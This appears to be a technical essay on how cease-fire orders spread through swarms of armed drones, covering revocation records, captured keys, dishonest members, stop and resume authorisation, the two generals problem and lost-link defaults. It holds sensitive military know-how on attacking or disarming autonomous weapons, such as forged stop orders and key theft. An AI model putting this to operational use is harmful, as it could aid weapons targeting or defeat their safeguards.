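The drones can merge rules easily if each change only removes something from the original permission. Suppose one group learns that it may not attack within 500 metres of a house, and another learns that it may not attack north of the river. When they meet, both groups apply both restrictions. If *P* is the set of attacks originally allowed and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sets the two changes forbid, the drones may carry out only the attacks in *P* that are in neither *R*₁ nor *R*₂. The result is the same whichever restriction arrives first, and receiving the same restriction twice changes nothing.

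Replacing a rule doesn't work this way. Suppose one commander changes "attack launchers and trucks" to "attack only launchers" while another changes it to "attack only trucks". If the drones follow only the later order, they discard the other commander's decision. If they apply both, they may attack nothing, which is safe but not what either commander wanted.

Narrowing the rules also does less harm while a change is still spreading. A drone that has received only one of the two restrictions may attack some targets it should now spare, but none outside the original permission. The restrictions can only accumulate, though, and after several hours they may leave the swarm with nothing it can attack. Widening the rules again requires a replacement order, with the problems that brings. A drone that can't recognize a house would also have to treat the first restriction as a ban on every attack.

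### Cancelled permissions that come back

Suppose the commander revokes permission to attack a launcher, and drone B deletes it from its target list. Later B meets drone A, which hasn't received the revocation and still lists the launcher. When they compare lists, B copies the target it lacks and can attack the launcher again.

Demers and colleagues found this problem at Xerox, where deleted directory entries could be "resurrected" from old copies on other servers. They replaced each deleted entry with a death certificate, a timestamped record of the deletion. The certificate spreads like any other entry, and when a server has both the certificate and an older copy of the deleted item, it removes the copy. In the swarm, B would keep a record that the commander cancelled the river launcher as a target at minute 40, and would pass that record to A instead of accepting the target again.

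Death certificates pile up, so servers have to discard them eventually. A server could wait until all the others have confirmed receipt, but in one network of several hundred servers there was a good chance that at least one would be out of reach for hours or days. Holding each certificate for a fixed time, such as 30 days, is much simpler, but if an older copy of the deleted item turns up after the certificate is gone, it can spread again.

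Dormant death certificates reduce this risk. After an initial period, most servers delete the certificate, but a few chosen at random keep it much longer. If one of these servers receives an old copy of the deleted item, it reactivates the certificate and spreads it again. Demers and colleagues estimated that this could extend protection against old copies from 30 days to several years without using more storage.

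A reactivated revocation certificate must not cancel a newer decision. Suppose the commander revokes permission for the river launcher at minute 40 and restores it at minute 70. At minute 90, an old copy of the original permission reactivates the revocation certificate. If the certificate's timestamp changed to minute 90, it would cancel the permission restored at minute 70. Each certificate therefore keeps its original timestamp, which determines what it cancels, and has a second timestamp that controls only how long it keeps spreading.

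The method breaks down if servers discard a certificate before it has reached all of them. Old copies then repeatedly reactivate certificates, and the extra traffic slows their spread further. A swarm that discarded revocations after 30 minutes would risk the same failure, because in the random-meeting model a message takes an expected 35 minutes to reach all 19 drones. Relying on a few dormant copies is also riskier in combat. If only four of the 19 drones hold copies and the enemy shoots down ten at random, the chance of losing all four is about 5 percent.

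A drone has little reason to delete revocations early during a flight, since a thousand of them at 200 bytes each take up only 200 kilobytes. It can keep each one until the authorization it cancels has expired, plus a margin for clock errors. After that, it can delete the revocation safely because it would reject any old copy of the authorization as expired.

### The keys of a captured drone

An enemy who captures a drone may also get its keys. PX4 warns that anyone with physical access to the memory card can read the signing key. If the whole swarm shared one key, the enemy could sign orders to every other drone. If the drone carried only the commander's public key and its own private key, the enemy could pose as that drone but not as the commander.

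*Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes how a control station can exclude a captured drone. The station adds it to a revocation list, raises a counter and broadcasts a signed notice encrypted with a key that all the drones share. The captured drone can read the notice but can't forge one, because it lacks the station's private key. At the next key change, the station sends the new group key only to the remaining drones.

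An uncompromised drone that is out of contact misses the notice that another drone has been captured, so it continues to accept that drone's messages. It also misses the new group key, so it can't read later broadcasts, which could include a stand-down order. If stand-down orders are signed but not encrypted, the drone can read them without the new key. The enemy could read them too, but that matters little after a cease-fire.

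Before a drone trusts a target report or an acknowledgment from another drone, it also needs to check the sender's credential, a signed record that links the sender to its key. There are three common ways to handle a credential that is no longer valid.

A drone can check a revocation list offline, but the check is only as good as the latest copy it has received. *P3CDA* (2026) combines such a list with one short number, which the system recalculates whenever it excludes a drone. The other drones must then update their own tokens. An honest drone that misses the update may be unable to prove that it still belongs, and others can mistake it for an excluded one.

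In an online status check, the drone queries a server to find out whether a credential is still valid. If it can't reach the server, it must either accept the credential without confirmation or reject it.

Short-lived credentials require neither a revocation list nor an answer to a status check. If they last 30 minutes, other drones will stop trusting a captured drone within half an hour, even if they haven't received news of the capture. But a drone that hasn't been captured and spends two hours out of contact at the far end of the strip will also lack a valid credential for at least the last 90 minutes. Short-lived credentials still seem the best of the three options for a swarm that often loses contact, provided an expired credential never prevents a drone from delivering a stop order. The commander's signature protects the order, so even an untrusted drone can carry it safely.

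An enemy could also steal the commander's key. TUF recommends requiring several signatures and making keys quick to replace. Drones must also refuse key records older than the ones they hold. Otherwise, as an early TUF specification points out, an attacker could bring a stolen key back into use by replaying records from before its revocation.

### Swarms with dishonest members

A captured drone that can't forge orders can still withhold them, report false positions or claim to have seen a target. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a review of such threats, warns that attackers who take over a few drones can spread their influence through the links between members. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a method for detecting tampering in which each drone uses protected hardware to compare its software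 with an approved version, then shares the result with other drones. But a drone with approved software can still pass on false information if its sensors are faulty.

Swarm members can also vote out those that seem dishonest. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested this with 12 simulated robots that had to estimate how much of a floor was white (the correct answer was 25 percent). Some dishonest robots always reported zero. Others reported nine percentage points below the group's average to evade an earlier defence, which rejected only reports more than ten points away.

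About every eight minutes, each robot could list those it suspected, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. New robots had to contribute either one or ten valid estimates before they could vote. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

In the hardest test, all 12 robots were honest at first. Two dishonest ones joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined each time the swarm removed a robot. With the short waiting period, the dishonest share rose as high as 100 percent and stayed high, as newcomers quickly voted out honest robots. With the longer waiting period, the dishonest share peaked at 80 percent, then fell below 33 percent. The researchers added no dishonest robots in the last 15 minutes, a break that a real enemy might not allow. Single runs with eight real robots showed a similar pattern.

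The waiting period clearly helped, but voting removed some honest robots, and in an armed swarm one of those could be the only drone carrying a stand-down order. Removing honest robots could also stall the blockchain, the shared record that counted the votes, leaving the swarm unable to make further decisions. A partition might have a similar effect by separating the voters.

A good record doesn't prove that a robot is honest either. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots earned tokens for useful contributions to a shared computer model. Up to four clever dishonest robots barely slowed the work. But three or more of them consistently earned more tokens than the honest robots, and with a majority of the tokens they could have begun manipulating the model together.

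Voting is useful for checking things a signature can't verify, such as whether a drone's target reports are believable, but it shouldn't determine whether an order is genuine. If ten of 19 drones send false votes, they can outvote the rest, but they can't forge the commander's signature.

### Easy to stop, hard to resume

Armed forces often make it easier to stop firing than to start again. According to SimCT's *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a manual for a gunfire simulator, anyone who sees an unsafe situation can order a ship to stop firing, but the person who gave that order must cancel it before the mission continues. For air attacks, according to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep, crews may agree that any participant can abort by saying "abort" three times, or they may require more proof in the form of a code. The U.S. Marine Corps' *NATO Close Air Support Formats* includes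 a check-in form with separate lines for authentication and the abort code.

A swarm could follow the same principle. A stop would need only one commander's signature, while a resumption would need two signatures and a list of every stop it lifts. If a drone had received stop 41 and another stop, and the resumption listed only stop 41, the drone would continue to hold its fire.

An enemy could disarm the swarm with a forged stop order, and events on Poland's railways show that this is a realistic concern. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported that unauthorized radio signals had stopped 25 trains in four regions in one day. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the number stopped or delayed over the preceding weekend at nearly 100. The problem was not new. INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail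 Networks in Poland* describes an audit that covered such disruptions from 2020 to 2023.

False alarms delayed 25 trains by an average of seven minutes and put no passengers in danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. It makes sense for a train to obey a doubtful stop signal when stopping does so little harm. But if a swarm hunting missile launchers stops for seven minutes, a launcher may have time to fire and drive away.

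A stop order can be easy to issue without being easy to forge. Ten officers could each have the power to stop the swarm with a signed order, while an order to resume the attack would need signatures from two of them. More keys also give an enemy more to steal. If each of the ten keys has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others, an enemy has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one, enough for a false stop, and about a 0.4 percent chance of getting at least two, enough for a false order to resume. This rule therefore trades a higher risk of a false stop for a much lower risk of a false attack order.

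A forged stop order's advantage over jamming depends on what the drones do when they lose contact. If they must stop attacking after too long without contact, a jammer can already disarm them, and a forged order arguably adds little, though it works at once and stays in force after the jamming ends. If they are allowed to keep attacking without contact, a forged order can stop them when jamming alone can't.

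A third option is to make a drone's response depend on the proof that the order is genuine. *Gunnery Officer*, a set of US Navy training notes, distinguishes "cease fire", after which the crew drops its aiming solution, from "check fire", after which it keeps the solution and stays ready to continue. Similarly, a drone could pause for two minutes when it receives an unsigned stop order, while still tracking the target, and stop completely only when it receives a signed one. But an enemy could send false stop orders repeatedly. If the drones start ignoring unsigned orders after the third, they may also ignore a real one from a soldier who has no key.

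How much proof a drone should require before obeying a stop order depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, *M* the harm from ignoring a genuine order and *F* the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a genuine order is nine times as harmful as obeying a false one, the drone should obey when *p* is above 10 percent. If obeying a false order is four times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one, it should obey only when *p* is above 80 percent. That could be the case for drones protecting a city from incoming missiles, where obeying a false order would lead to civilian deaths. Obeying on weak evidence therefore suits a swarm searching for targets to attack better than one defending people.

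A resumption order can also include a delay before it takes effect. Zakir and colleagues point to digital finance systems that wait between approving a rule change and applying it, so that someone can catch a malicious change. A resumption could take effect 25 minutes after the commander issues it. If the commander withdrew it immediately, about 16 of the 19 drones would, on average, receive the withdrawal in time under the random-meeting model. But when the resumption is genuine, the delay prevents the swarm from attacking the enemy's launchers for 25 minutes.

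## When only part of the swarm has the new order

While a stand-down order is spreading, some drones have stopped and others are still free to attack. In the random-meeting model, about 16 of the 19 drones have the order 25 minutes after the cease-fire and three do not. The commander doesn't know which three, and the other drones don't have that information either.

### Four stages of an order

| Stage | Example | What it makes possible |
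|---|---|---|
| The commander has sent the order | Order 41 leaves the station at minute 40 | Nothing yet |
| A drone has it | Drone 7 accepts order 41 at minute 55 | Drone 7 stops attacking |
| The commander knows that the drone has it | Drone 7's acknowledgment arrives at minute 68 | The commander can concentrate on the other drones |
| The order is common knowledge | Everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end | Actions that all must take together or not at all |

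*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a machine as "knowing" a fact if the fact is true in every situation that would have left the machine with the same information.

The muddy children puzzle shows why common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both already know that at least one child is muddy when their father announces it. He then asks whether either child can prove their own forehead is muddy, and neither can. Alice now realizes that Bob must see mud on her, because otherwise he would have known that he was the muddy one. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer correctly when their father asks again. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

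An order passed from drone to drone resembles the private version, because all 19 drones may have order 41 without any of them knowing that the others have it.

### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the classic version of this problem in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

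General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A can't rely on B to attack until B's acknowledgment arrives, and B can't rely on A to attack without knowing that it arrived. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgment, but then A needs to know that this message arrived too.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan worked after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other one must attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work with one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because B would then never have heard of the attack.

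Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if messages can get lost, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Under any plan that meets the generals' conditions, therefore, neither ever attacks. Allowing the generals to attack at different times doesn't help, because no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A plan can make a joint attack very likely, though, if messengers usually get through.

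Uncertain delays can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose an undated message takes either no time or exactly one minute. The sender has to wait a minute to be sure the receiver has it, and each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another minute. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, consider this standard too strict because under it even two people shaking hands never gain common knowledge of their deal. Their definition is based on what each person knows at a particular event, such as sending or receiving a message, rather than at one shared instant. In their example, a general learns at noon that conditions favour an attack at sundown and sends a messenger who takes one to two hours. Both generals have time to prepare and can safely do so. Because the messenger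 in this example always arrives, the definition handles uncertain delay but does not help when jamming may block the message altogether.

### Why a drone can stop alone

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' failure to the fact that they need common knowledge and can't gain it. A drone that receives a stand-down order doesn't normally need common knowledge, because it does what the commander wanted even if it stops alone, whereas a general who attacks alone loses the battle.

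*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) states the principle that if an action requires some condition to hold, whoever takes the action must know that it holds. A general must therefore know that the other general will attack too, while a drone that is told to stop needs to know only that the order is genuine and current, which it can check from its own memory.

The impossibility result rules out some guarantees that a headquarters might want. If drones keep attacking when they receive no message, no exchange of messages over unreliable links can guarantee that either all 19 stop or none do, except by ensuring that no drone ever stops. Nor can any exchange guarantee that once one drone stops, all the others eventually will.

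Each drone should stop as soon as it has checked the stand-down order, whatever its neighbours are doing. If software that lets drones negotiate their tasks also made them agree before standing down, it would needlessly recreate the generals' problem.

Halpern and Moses mention that the time can become common knowledge without messages. If everyone has the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. An authorization that expires at a set time uses this to end an attack without a further order.

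### When one drone's stop affects another

A drone that stops before the others can still cause problems if they depend on it. One drone may watch for air defences while another approaches a launcher. If the watching drone receives order 41 and flies home, its partner continues without warning of threats. It would be safer for the watching drone to stop its own attacks but keep watching until its partner has the order too.

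Dependence between drones can also make a partial stop more effective. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) describes a simulated system in which an armed drone may engage a target only while another drone tracks it. Stopping either drone prevents the attack, as long as a stopped drone also stops tracking for others. If six of the 19 drones lack the order, there is a 32 percent chance that a drone picked at random lacks it, but only a 9 percent chance that two drones picked at random both do. The chance for actual partners would probably be higher, because they tend to fly close together and are often cut off together.

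Drones that divide the airspace also depend on one another. If each searches at its own height, one that has received a recall may descend through the others' heights on its way home. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 100 kilometres an hour, close the distance by 56 metres every second. Planners can reduce the risk of collision before take-off by reserving a height for return flights that no searching drone uses. A returning drone then doesn't need information about which others have received the recall, although it still has to reach that height safely.

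The tasks a stopped drone drops are harder to handle. Suppose drone 4 is on its way to attack a launcher when the cease-fire begins, and drone 9 is nearby but about to lose contact with drone 4.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 | The commander issues order 41 |
| 46 | Drones 4 and 9 exchange status messages for the last time |
| 48 | Drone 4 receives order 41 and gives up its attack |
| 51 | After five minutes without a message, drone 9 counts drone 4 as lost and takes over its target, 15 kilometres away |
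| 60 | Drone 9 reaches the launcher and attacks under order 40 |
| 65 | Drone 9 receives order 41 |

Drone 4 obeyed the stand-down order, but another drone took over its attack. If the two had still been in contact, drone 4 could have passed on the order. The danger comes from software that reassigns a drone's task when that drone goes silent.

Waiting longer would have helped in this case, though no fixed limit is long enough for every partition. With a limit of 15 minutes instead of five, drone 9 would have taken over at minute 61 and received the order at minute 65, five minutes before reaching the launcher.

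A stricter rule would let a drone without a link to the commander take over a silent neighbour's search, but not its attack. A drone should take over an attack only if the neighbour can no longer carry it out and the commander still wants it, and the neighbour's silence doesn't establish either condition. The military drawback is that an enemy who shoots down drone 4 also saves the launcher, at least until the swarm regains contact.

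### Orders that take effect at a stated time

Some changes work better if all the drones make them at the same time. For example, a commander might order them all to leave the strip at minute 100, so that no drone flies home through an area that others are still searching.

Halpern and Moses call the resulting state timestamped common knowledge. When its own clock reaches a stated time, each participant knows that the plan applies, that the others know this when their clocks reach the same time, and so on. If all the clocks agree exactly, this is common knowledge. If the clocks differ by up to a second, the drones act within a second of one another.

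The sender has to schedule the order to take effect late enough that every drone has received it. Suppose the commander sends the order at minute 40, delivery takes at most 60 minutes, and clocks differ by at most one second. The earliest safe time is then one second after minute 100. Over a jammed network, however, there is no maximum delivery time.

Ordinary clock drift matters little for a cease-fire. A clock that gains or loses ten parts per million is off by 0.07 seconds after two hours. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions would then differ by 0.14 seconds. A drone flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 40 metres in that time, which could matter when flight paths cross. A faulty clock is much more serious, because a drone whose clock is ten minutes slow will continue for ten minutes after the others have changed course.

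A common start time for the stop itself would do harm, because drones that had already received the order would be free to attack until minute 100. The commander can avoid this by ordering drones to stop attacking as soon as they receive the order and to leave the strip at minute 100.

A scheduled departure can still go wrong if one drone receives the order late. In the random-meeting model, the order takes more than an hour to reach the last drone in about one case in 50. A drone that receives it at minute 110 can detect from the stated time that it is late. But the other drones left on schedule and had no information that it had stayed behind, so it may have lost its relay or the partner that was watching for air defences.

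The order should therefore tell drones that receive it late what to do, such as stop attacking, keep to their assigned height and report to the station. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) discusses related plans in which participants act at precise intervals. Drones could leave one minute apart, but a drone that missed its turn would need a new departure time that no other drone was using.

### Acknowledgments and silence

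A useful acknowledgment identifies the drone and the order, and reports that the drone has disabled its attacks. If the radio confirms only that it received a message, the commander still doesn't know whether the weapon's software has acted on it.

Drones can combine acknowledgments as they carry them back. Each drone keeps a list of the drones that have confirmed order 41, and when two meet, they merge their lists. The list fits into three bytes because it needs only a yes or no for each of the 19 drones.

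The drones need to exchange lists of which drones have confirmed the order, because adding totals can count the same drone twice. If one drone has confirmations from five drones and another from four, with two drones on both lists, the totals add up to nine but only seven drones have confirmed. Each acknowledgment also needs its own signature, or a captured drone could falsely report that the whole swarm had stopped. Nineteen 64-byte signatures take up 1,216 bytes, which is still small.

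On a working mesh, a relay can collect replies from the drones beyond it and forward them together. This saves radio time, but one missing reply could hold up all the others, so the relay should forward what it has after a short wait and send the rest later.

In the random-meeting model, the last drone receives the order after an expected 35 minutes, and its acknowledgment takes another 13 minutes or so on average to reach the station. The commander therefore can't expect a complete list until nearly 50 minutes after issuing the order. For part of that time, the whole swarm has stopped without the commander knowing.

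The drones don't know whether their acknowledgments have arrived. In the two generals problem, this uncertainty keeps the generals from committing to an attack, but a drone can stay stopped without an answer. The station can also broadcast a list of the drones it has heard from, so that those drones no longer need to repeat their acknowledgments.

A missing acknowledgment has several possible causes. The enemy may have destroyed the drone. Jamming may have blocked the order, or only the reply. The drone may be keeping radio silence. It may also have received the order but not acted on it, because it has a fault or is under enemy control.

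Suppose an enemy shoots down 15 of 100 drones before they receive a stand-down order. Of the remaining 85, 68 receive it and stop, and 51 of those get an acknowledgment back to the station. The station has no reply from 49 drones, of which 15 are destroyed, 17 have stopped and 17 may still be attacking. The commander can't tell which are which and has to treat all 49 as active.

A reporting deadline makes silence more informative. In a further test of their exploration system, Tian and colleagues had the operator change the time limit during the mission, and the robots still kept within it. If a drone misses its deadline, something has probably gone wrong, though the silence doesn't show what. A drone that reports on time may still be reporting falsely.

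### Does it help to wait before giving a new command?

Experiments on redirecting swarms have mostly tested changes of direction or opinion, so their results don't all apply to a stop order. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested how delay affects a swarm's operator. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once.

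Each person completed one mission without delay, one with a ten-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a display that predicted the robots' positions. They found an average of 19.86 targets without delay, 16.71 with the delay alone, and 18.86 with the delay and the predictive display. The average with the predictive display did not differ significantly from the average without delay.

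When an operator chose a new direction, each robot interpreted it with some error. The robots then corrected the error by repeatedly averaging their directions with those of their neighbours. A new command introduced fresh errors, so the operator could do better by leaving the swarm alone for a while. Walker and colleagues call this effect "neglect benevolence".

The evidence for this effect is indirect. With the delay, operators gave an average of 17.76 direction commands instead of 27.81, and the swarm stayed better connected (an algebraic connectivity of 0.111 instead of 0.084), but the operators found fewer targets. The experiment did not assign operators different waiting times, so it can't establish how much waiting alone would have helped.

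Later work supports the idea more directly. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple systems and develops a way to calculate the best moment to issue a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) finds that people can learn to issue commands close to that moment.

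None of this is a reason to delay a stand-down order. Waiting helps by letting robots settle on a shared direction, which a drone doesn't need in order to stop attacking. Walker and colleagues included a stop command, which switched off the robots' motors, but they reported no separate results for it. Once a formation's attacks have stopped, a commander might reasonably wait before ordering it to turn for home.

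Delay also affects a stop order less than it affects steering, because steering requires constant correction and a stop order has to arrive only once. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that ten people remotely controlling a single robot performed significantly worse at delays of only 200 to 300 milliseconds.

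### Following a leader or averaging with neighbours

A command can spread through a swarm explicitly, with robots following a leader they recognize, or tacitly, with robots responding to their neighbours without knowing who is leading. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods in *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms*. In the explicit method, each robot copied the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that had already done so. In the tacit method, each robot matched the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it sensed. The explicit method was significantly more effective, but the tacit method kept the swarm more cohesive.

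Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, repeated the comparison with human operators. The explicit method was again significantly better at moving the swarm between goals, and the tacit method again improved cohesion. In simulation, sensing errors had hurt the explicit method more than the tacit one, but with human operators they hurt both equally.

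*Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up with several leaders, again found that errors affected the explicit method more, so that question remains open. The researchers also varied how many hops a robot could be from its nearest leader. Operators reached far fewer goals when the limit rose from one hop to two, but results were similar at two, three and four hops.

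The case for explicit spreading is stronger for a stop order than these results alone suggest. A drone that averaged its behaviour with four neighbours that were still attacking would dilute the order, and there is no sensible average of attacking and not attacking. Extra hops should also matter less, because a signed order arrives either intact or not at all, whereas a robot that copies its neighbour's direction may also copy the neighbour's error.

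### When more communication slows a change

*When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) found that robots could adapt better to a change when they communicated with fewer others. The study used 50 Kilobots, small and very simple robots, which had to agree on the best of several sites. At first all the robots favoured a site with a quality of 0.6. Then a site with a quality of 0.8 appeared, and a few robots discovered it.

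The researchers ran 100 simulations and six trials with real robots for each communication range. A run succeeded if more than 80 percent of the robots, on average, favoured the new site during the last ten minutes. Every run succeeded with short-range communication, but the swarm could not adapt reliably when every robot could communicate with every other.

The explanation is that each robot changed its mind by picking one message at random from those it received, and robots that favoured a better site sent messages more often. If one robot within range favours the new, better site and 48 favour the old one, a listening robot has only about a 3 percent chance of picking a message about the new site. If it can receive messages from only one supporter of each site, the chance is more than half. A small group can therefore win over its neighbours before the majority wins the group back.

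*The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring* (Aust, Talamali and colleagues, 2022) extended this line of work to robots that sense slowly.

This warning would be a poor reason to limit communication during a cease-fire, because a drone should obey one valid copy of a stand-down order without a vote, even if 18 neighbours send it the old order. Talamali and colleagues also found that when no voting is involved, information spreads fastest through a fully connected network. Their warning does apply to software that puts the order to a vote, where better radios could make the stop less likely to succeed.

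### Supervising attacks over a poor network

Southern's study is the closest of these experiments to an armed mission. Four simulated drones searched for ten targets, and an operator had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch. Southern tested three networks. In one, the drones and the station were all directly linked to one another. Another split the drones into two groups, each linked to the station. In the third, messages could travel only one way around a ring.

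The delay on each link ranged from zero to ten seconds. Southern also varied how often the software prompted the operator to review the plan, and ran each of the 126 combinations 30 times, or 3,780 ten-minute missions in total. Real people could not have completed so many, so Southern built a simulated operator from the behaviour of 30 people in an earlier experiment. The simulated operator took about four seconds on average to confirm a launch.

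Poor communication had little effect on the search. A short delay lowered the share of targets found by two to four percentage points, and longer delays lowered it no further. It reduced the success of attacks much more. Compared with no delay, a four-second delay lowered the share of hostile targets destroyed by about ten points, and a ten-second delay lowered it by about 17. The ring performed worst. Splitting the drones into two groups made no significant difference. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning made up for poor communication.

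The simulated operator matched the original participants when there was no delay, but Southern did not test whether real people would change their behaviour as delays grew. The longest delay tested was also far shorter than the half hour or more that a drone in the cease-fire case may spend out of contact.

Even so, the results are consistent with jamming being able to act as a stop order when an operator has to approve each launch. In the ring with ten-second delays, a request and its answer take 50 seconds in total. If the commander learns of a cease-fire just after approving a launch, the cancellation may arrive too late to stop it, but the commander can refuse every later request.

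## What members do while out of contact

A drone that has lost contact can't request approval for an attack or receive a stand-down order. It follows the default behavior that its programmers and commander chose before take-off for a lost link. In the launcher search, this choice determines what the last group does from the cease-fire at minute 40 until the order reaches it at minute 65.

Planners can decide separately where a drone flies and whether it may attack. It can head home and still have permission to attack a launcher on the way, or keep searching with its weapon switched off.

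| Default behavior | What it needs | How it fails | How an enemy could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission, including new attacks | Reliable target recognition and rules that still fit the situation | The drone attacks under a stale order | Decoys can use up its weapons while nobody can correct it |
| Attack only targets a human has already chosen | A way to recognize each target again | The target has moved, or the commander has cancelled it | Any launcher that appears after contact ends is safe |
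| Observe without attacking | Working sensors and a later chance to report | The drone watches a launcher fire | Jamming protects every target |
| Loiter | Fuel and safe airspace | Fuel runs out before contact returns | A circling drone is easy to find and shoot down |
| Seek contact | A good position estimate and a likely place for a link | The link is missing there too | Jamming draws drones away from the search |
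| Return to base | Navigation, fuel and a safe route | The drone flies the wrong way, or its own side fires on it | The drone can reveal where the base is |
| Land | Clear ground and a way to detect people on it | The drone hits someone or comes down in enemy territory | The enemy captures the drone and its weapon |
| Disable the weapon | A switch that works without a link | A fault leaves the weapon armed | A short interruption can disarm the drone for the whole flight |

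### Attacking without a link

CODE's drones continued their simulated attack mission when they lost contact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, describes this kind of autonomy as a "fail-safe" that lets a mission succeed despite jamming.

Safety engineers are more concerned with whether people survive a failure than with whether the mission continues. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and surroundings. By that definition, a drone with an armed weapon can be in a safe state while it engages a target. That state is no longer safe after a cease-fire, but a drone without a link cannot detect that one has begun. Its default behavior can therefore become unsafe without any change on board.

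Limiting attacks to targets that a human has already chosen removes part of the risk. The Department of Defense's earlier directive on autonomous weapons required this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications. Its replacement, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer states this requirement but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Permission to attack "any launcher inside the strip" therefore doesn't meet the definition, because no person has selected the launcher that the drone finds.

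For some weapons now in use, it is harder to tell whether a human chose the target. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggests that Ukrainian weapons that keep heading for a target after losing their link may use a library of permitted target types. A human has chosen the target if the weapon uses the library to keep tracking the vehicle its operator picked, but not if it loses that vehicle and uses the library to find another. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine and that most systems use autonomy to steer through jamming or guide a weapon over the final stretch.

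A commander's choice of target can also become outdated. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away half an hour after the commander selects it, and a bus may be in its place. The drone therefore has to recognize the launcher, not just fly to its last known position.

A drone that only observes can't hit the bus, and it can pass on the launcher's latest position at its next contact. But it may film the launcher firing at a city without stopping it. The Cipher Brief makes a related point about air defence, that more civilians and soldiers may die if a human must approve every interception during a mass drone attack. Observing is therefore a risky default for a swarm that protects people.

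Disabling the weapon gives stronger protection than withholding permission, because a software error can't restore the attack. The Department of Defense recommends an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, and a preset safe state for serious failures. It also recommends treating a system as unsafe until someone has verified its state. Nobody can verify the state of a drone that is out of contact, so the commander has to count it as armed even if its default is to disarm. Permanently disarming drones after every dropout would also leave the swarm useless within minutes. Permanent disarming makes more sense before landing, or after a gap so long that the drone will have to return anyway.

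### Waiting, seeking a link or going home

Small drones often follow several default actions in sequence. *DesCert* (2022) describes a design in which the ground station regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message that confirms the link. If none arrives for three seconds, the drone flies to a preset rally point, circles there and tries to hold a connection for five seconds. If it can't, it returns to its launch point. After three losses, it returns there because the link is too unreliable.

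These settings would send nearly the whole launcher-search swarm home the first time a hill blocked its links. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which a robotics team used for exploration drones in a competition. The operator gave each drone its mission before it left line of sight. The drone then flew out of contact, completed the mission or failed, and came back before its battery ran out. The team planned for the lost link and did not treat it as a fault. An armed swarm needs to combine the two approaches, so that its lost-link response starts only when a gap lasts longer than the planners expected.

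The right response also depends on which of the drone's systems still work. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes that a drone hover through a temporary loss of communication and return to base after a permanent one. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. If it cannot do that, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Jamming often blocks radio and satellite navigation together, so a drone that needs to return to base because it has lost contact may be unable to find its way.

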